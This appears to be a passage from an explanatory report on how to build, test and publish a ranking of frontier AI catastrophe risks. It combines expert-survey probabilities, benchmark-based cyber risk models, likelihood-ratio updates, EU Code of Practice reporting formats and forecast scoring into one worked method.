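|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
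| E | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.33 |

A and F take the top two places in every column, so a budget for two investigations should go to them whichever correlation is right. B's position is less secure because its estimate depends heavily on its index value of 80, and the index loses weight as the correlation rises. Above a correlation of 0.71, the index's weight turns negative and B falls below C, even though both are rated high and B's index value is twice C's. An analyst who rules out negative weights would instead give the index no weight, leaving B, C and E tied for third.

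## How would a ranking of frontier AI risks be built and checked?

The five risks that Saeri and colleagues found most severe make a convenient test case, because all five have a panel rating and only some have anything like an index. The ranking needs one target quantity, and the figures below use the probability of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, because mean severity ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 across the five. These probabilities summarise the panel's beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as calibrated real-world frequencies.

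### Tiers instead of five ranks

A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. For dangerous capabilities it runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, so the standard error is 9.5/3.92 = 2.42 points. The same sum gives 3.16 for weapons and cyberattacks, 3.24 for power centralization, 2.45 for competitive dynamics and 2.35 for false information. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the probability that one risk's average truly exceeds another's is

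Φ((a − b) / √(s² + t²))

where a and b are the two averages, s and t are their standard errors, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. Dangerous capabilities leads weapons by 0.5 points, with a combined standard error of 3.98, which gives 0.55. The table shows the probability that the risk in each row exceeds the risk in each column.

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization | Competitive dynamics | False information |
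|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | – | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Power centralization | – | – | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Competitive dynamics | – | – | – | 0.87 |

The top two risks are about equally likely to be in either order. Even the two differences that pass the usual 95% test (at least 0.975 here) are doubtful, because with ten comparisons each one should meet a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among the ten raises the threshold to 0.9975, which no pair reaches.

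It would be misleading to publish ranks one to five on this evidence. Three tiers fit it better:

- upper: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, which both stand clearly above at least one other risk
- unsettled: power centralization and competitive dynamics, which the survey can't separate from any of the others
- lower: false information

The matching rank intervals are first to fourth for each risk in the upper tier, first to fifth for the unsettled pair, and third to fifth for false information.

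The independence assumption probably makes these intervals too wide. Most experts rated several risks, and an expert who worries about everything raises the averages for all the risks they rated without changing the differences between them. If the averages had a correlation of 0.5, the probability that dangerous capabilities exceeds competitive dynamics would rise from 0.92 to 0.98. The data are public, so an analyst could check this by resampling the experts and recalculating the differences each time.

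Errors that the experts share work the other way, because the published intervals capture only the variation between experts.

### Adding an index that covers one risk

Suppose a new cyber test gives an alarming result in 60% of the futures that lead to a weapons or cyber catastrophe and in 40% of the futures that don't. An alarming result then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises the probability for weapons and cyberattacks from 21.0% to 28.5%. A reassuring result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and lowers the probability from 21.0% to 15.1%.

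| Risk | Survey alone | Alarming cyber result | Reassuring cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (1st) | 21.5% (2nd) | 21.5% (1st) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (2nd) | 28.5% (1st) | 15.1% (4th) |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (3rd) | 18.0% (3rd) | 18.0% (2nd) |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (4th) | 16.6% (4th) | 16.6% (3rd) |
| False information | 12.8% (5th) | 12.8% (5th) | 12.8% (5th) |

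Weapons and cyberattacks ranks either first or fourth. Power centralization stays at 18.0% regardless of events because no index measures it, so its rank changes only when another risk moves past it. Whether an index covers a risk can therefore determine its rank, and the risks at the top and bottom of such a list will tend to be those that someone has found a way to test.

This isn't a bias in the ordinary sense, because the alarming result has a 44% chance and the average of 28.5% and 15.1%, weighted by their chances, is the original 21.0%. It becomes a bias if alarming results are more likely to reach the analyst than reassuring ones (or the reverse, when developers withhold bad news), or if the analyst counts a result that the experts already expected. The panel gave its last ratings in November 2025, presumably knowing that models would improve, so only the part of a later score that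 would have surprised the panel should change the odds.

A likelihood ratio of only 1.03 is enough to lift weapons above dangerous capabilities, so almost any alarming cyber evidence would change which risk ranks first. The ranking also depends on which risks the analyst applies the test result to. The survey's definition of dangerous capabilities includes hacking, so an alarming cyber result arguably bears on both risks. If the ratio of 1.5 applies to both, dangerous capabilities rises to 29.1% and stays first.

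Treating the ratio as exact also hides uncertainty. With a ratio of exactly 1.5 for weapons alone, the probability that weapons ranks above dangerous capabilities is 0.94. If the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 2.25, the probability falls to 0.87. A published ranking should show the order with and without the index, so that readers can see what the index changes.

### Asking experts how far a test result should move them

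The 1.5 is invented, and one way to replace it with a real figure is to ask experts before the result arrives. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the answers of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the same study, the questions concerned 2028 and also covered how safeguards would change the risk.

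The odds rise about fivefold, but whether an analyst can treat that factor as a likelihood ratio depends on which question the experts answered. If 0.3% is an average over futures with and without these capabilities, a typical specialist can't have thought the capabilities more than 20% likely, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. If 0.3% instead describes a world without them, the fivefold rise measures their effect, and applying it to a forecast that already allows for them would count the danger twice.

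The approach helps with a ranking because the experts commit to the size of the update before the test result is known, so nobody can choose a convenient ratio afterwards.

### From a benchmark to an amount of damage

The risk-modelling method that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 estimates each link between a capability and the harm. It extends the earlier cyber pilot, which covered only the malware step of one attack.

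The researchers first describe scenarios as combinations of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their example categories give 560 combinations, so they drop the implausible ones and look for those where AI would help the attacker most. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an explanation of the method for general readers, says that four cybersecurity experts helped narrow the list to nine. The researchers then break each scenario into the same kinds of component as in the pilot.

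An invented example shows the arithmetic. A gang can enter a company's network by phishing, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If it tries both and the outcomes are independent, it gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. It must then install malware (50%) and avoid detection (40%), so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.088. If 20 gangs each make ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $17.6 million a year.

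Suppose an AI model raises the phishing rate to 50% and the malware rate to 70%, attracts five more gangs and lets each gang make 15 attempts. The probability of success per attempt rises to 0.168, the number of attempts rises from 200 to 375, and expected damage rises to $63 million. About half of the proportional increase comes from the extra attempts, which a benchmark of hacking skill doesn't measure directly.

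The figures for the case without AI come from incident reports and historical rates, and an expert checks them. Murray and colleagues tested one of these reviewers by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and shows only that he could spot altered figures. The unaltered figures might still contain errors that he would also make.

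The team then uses benchmark tasks as a proxy for capability. It chose Cybench and BountyBench from more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. BountyBench uses real flaws from companies' bug-reporting schemes. As in the pilot, experts estimate success rates for attackers using models of increasing ability, this time with about five ability levels per step. A model is considered able to solve a task if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them with the help of skilled forecasters and revised them. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team doesn't ask about steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI.

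A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and multiplies them through the scenario. Each draw uses a single expert's answers, because averaging the experts at each step first can change the result considerably. Suppose one expert gives 20% for each of three steps and another gives 60%. Their totals are 0.8% and 21.6%, which average 11.2%. Averaging at each step first would give 40% per step and a total of only 6.4%, which largely leaves out the pessimist's scenario.

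### How well the method has held up

Most of the published tests concern the simulated experts, the language model with five profiles that Murray and colleagues use to save time. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) makes the general case for such panels: they are cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and reproducible enough for others to audit. Besides comparing the simulated estimates with those of two human groups, Murray and colleagues ran these checks:

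- From task descriptions alone, the model picked up signals of how long human teams had needed to solve the Cybench tasks.
- Its estimates of attackers' success rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks.
- The estimates moved in a sensible direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the defender's precautions.
- For AI systems with known scores on both benchmarks, the estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, or 5.73% in relative terms.

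Only the solve times come from outside the exercise, and they measure puzzle difficulty. The other checks on this list test consistency, which is weaker evidence of accuracy.

In the comparison of expected harm, the simulated experts gave a substantially lower estimate than the human experts of how much a model with top marks on Cybench would help attackers. The simulated experts' reason was that Cybench contains only competition puzzles. They may be right, but replacing a human panel with a simulated one would lower the estimate for cyberattacks. In a ranking where a ratio of 1.03 decides first place, that could change which risk ranks first.

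*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper on the nine scenarios, compares human and simulated estimates of total risk and identifies which factors contribute most to the uncertainty. Knowing those factors is useful for a ranking because it shows where another expert or a better test would narrow the interval most.

### Objections to the method

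Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have happened before. It would leave out, for example, an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a new kind of worm. They reply that novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This seems reasonable for a one-year estimate, but the survey asked about five years, so it doesn't apply to a ranking that combines the two.

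The scenarios also measure a different part of the risk from the survey. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, which the researchers say probably understates the total if a few attacks are far worse than the rest. They recommend modelling such extreme cases separately, and the survey's catastrophes are all extreme cases. Even if a model showed a tenfold increase in yearly ransomware damage, it could be of little use for estimating the probability that weapons and cyberattacks kill a million people.

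Benchmarks may transfer poorly to real attacks. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that some experts said the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the step they had to estimate. It describes its reliance on two benchmarks as probably its main limitation, and the researchers plan to add simulated networks, transcripts and incident records.

The method also treats the factors as independent, but an attack that works more often should attract more attackers. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 100 attempts and a 5% success rate, and the other with 500 attempts and a 25% success rate. The expected number of successes is (5 + 125)/2 = 65. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 300 × 0.15 = 45, which is too low. The researchers know how to model such links, but each one requires another estimate from the experts, and the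 researchers doubt that badly estimated links would improve the result.

A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* raised a more basic objection, that the organisers could instead show experts the AI model and ask how much damage it will do. The experts could then allow for things the scenarios omit, such as defenders improving their security as losses mount or governments intervening. The reader adds that agreement on narrow questions is not reassuring if the experts disagree about the total damage, because the organisers' choice of risk model then hides that disagreement.

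The researchers answer that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones lead people to imagine different scenarios. They cite studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the estimates, though they concede that these are old and may not apply. They also want to know where the risk comes from, which a single total doesn't show. They hope to ask both kinds of question in future and use the totals to correct the detailed model.

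Using both the survey and detailed models seems right for a ranking. The survey already supplies totals for 24 risks, and the models cover a handful of cyber scenarios. Where the two disagree, the gap is useful information that an average would hide.

The team's broader defence is a historical precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic use of probabilities in reactor safety. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk of an accident than the large failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such minor faults. The precedent supports writing assumptions down early, but it is weaker support for the numbers because, as the same reader argues, the model's structure determines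 much more of the result for a reactor than for cyberattacks.

### Combining evidence, and the EU's formats

No accepted procedure exists for merging all this evidence. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that test results alone cannot measure risk and that developers have little guidance on how to use them in a risk model. They list how to combine tests, usage data, incident reports and human uplift studies as an unsolved problem, and deliberately propose no solutions. Their review describes the risk-modelling method as progress, but this praise isn't independent, since Henry Papadatos co-wrote both.

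The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the format of an estimate largely to the developer. As Ziosi and colleagues summarise it, the Code accepts a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in words or in numbers. Its examples include

- a single class, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix cell in words, such as an unlikely event with a high impact
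- a matrix cell in numbers, with a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros

One developer could report "moderate" and another "2–5%, €1–10 billion", and nobody could rank the two without guessing what "moderate" means. Ranges are most useful for a combined ranking because an analyst can carry both ends through the calculation.

The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for uncertain tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. A margin can change the order of the risks. If they are ranked by the upper ends of their intervals, weapons and cyberattacks (27.5%) comes ahead of dangerous capabilities (26.4%), although weapons and cyberattacks has the lower average.

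A ranking of risks doesn't show whether their total is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find little work on how to add up risks that differ in how well they can be measured, or on whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole system. The survey by Saeri and colleagues can't supply a total either, because they didn't ask experts for the joint probability of catastrophe. The experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. If these were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same events triggered all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest probability given for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated.

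### Changing one assumption at a time

Before publishing, the analyst should change one choice at a time and record any change in the order. The table shows the results for the five risks. Unless noted otherwise, each test starts from the version with the alarming cyber result, in which the weapons and cyberattacks risk ranks first.

| Choice | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| sources | leave out the survey | no ranking, since four risks have no other evidence |
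| weights | count the cyber result at a tenth of its strength | weapons falls to 21.7% but stays first |
| class codes | rank the survey alone by mean severity | competitive dynamics rises from fourth to a tie for first |
| gap rule | let each risk without a test have an unseen result as strong as the cyber one, in either direction | weapons 1–2, dangerous capabilities 1–5, the rest 2–5 |
| shared error (ρ) | assume a correlation of 0.05 between raters' errors on each risk, in the survey alone | probability that dangerous capabilities exceeds false information falls from 0.995 to 0.85 |

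The gap rule has the largest effect on the ranking. Once the analyst accepts that a test of power centralization might have been as alarming as the cyber test, or as reassuring, only the measured risk has a narrow interval. The other risks could fall in almost any order.

The last row assumes that the shared errors differ between risks, because an error common to all five would not change their order. Nobody knows which kind of error dominates, so the order of the two settled pairs in the survey is less certain than their probabilities imply.

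The class codes also decide the order of competitive dynamics and power centralization, which reverses once the code for catastrophe rises from 5 to about 6 or 7. (The published means have only two decimals, so the exact point is uncertain.)

Each published rank interval should cover every rank the risk takes under the checks the analyst considers plausible. These intervals will often be wide. A reader who needs a shorter list can then see which assumption would have to be true to get one.

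### Testing the ranking against events

All these checks compare the ranking with other versions of itself. Checking it against actual events is much harder, because the survey's catastrophes are rare and its period runs until September 2030. If the experts' probabilities for all five risks are exactly right and the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of the five catastrophes happens by then. Five years without a catastrophe would favour a forecaster who had called all five impossible over the experts by a factor of only 2.7, and would provide almost no evidence about the order of the risks.

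Forecasts of smaller events can be proved wrong sooner. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions in advance for studies that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. They also expect some of their results to show up in data from security companies. One of their models, for attackers at the third of five skill levels, predicts a visible rise in one type of attack per ransomware group once AI models have mastered BountyBench. In these attacks, the group locks a victim's data and also threatens to publish it. If the rise doesn't come, something in their model is wrong. A rise would be harder to interpret, since AI models and criminal tactics keep changing at the same time.

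A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. For events with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 and one who says 90% will average 0.25. This gap is small compared with the random variation in a single forecast's score, so it takes about 84 independent events of this kind before the expected gap reaches two standard errors. Scoring a ranking on five or ten registered forecasts can therefore reveal only large mistakes.

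The forecasts should also cover risks that have no index. Otherwise the validation would repeat the coverage problem, and only the cyber estimates would improve. Experts can predict the share of AI computing power that the four largest owners will hold in two years, or how many safety commitments companies will drop, although no test of an AI model measures either. Good scores on such questions would still not validate the panel's estimates of harm, since it could predict the concentration of computing power well and be wrong about how much harm that concentration does.

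### What to publish with the ranking

Anyone who publishes such a ranking should disclose

- the target quantity, the period, and the safeguards it assumes
- how many people rated each risk, how the organisers found them, and when they gave their ratings
- which risks have an index, and the order with and without it
- the size of every update from a test result, who chose it, and whether they had already seen the result
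- the rule for missing results and for results that developers withheld
- the experts, data, tests and language models that more than one source relies on
- a rank interval for each risk, and every check that changed the order
- the registered forecasts, the dates when they can be scored, and the scores so far
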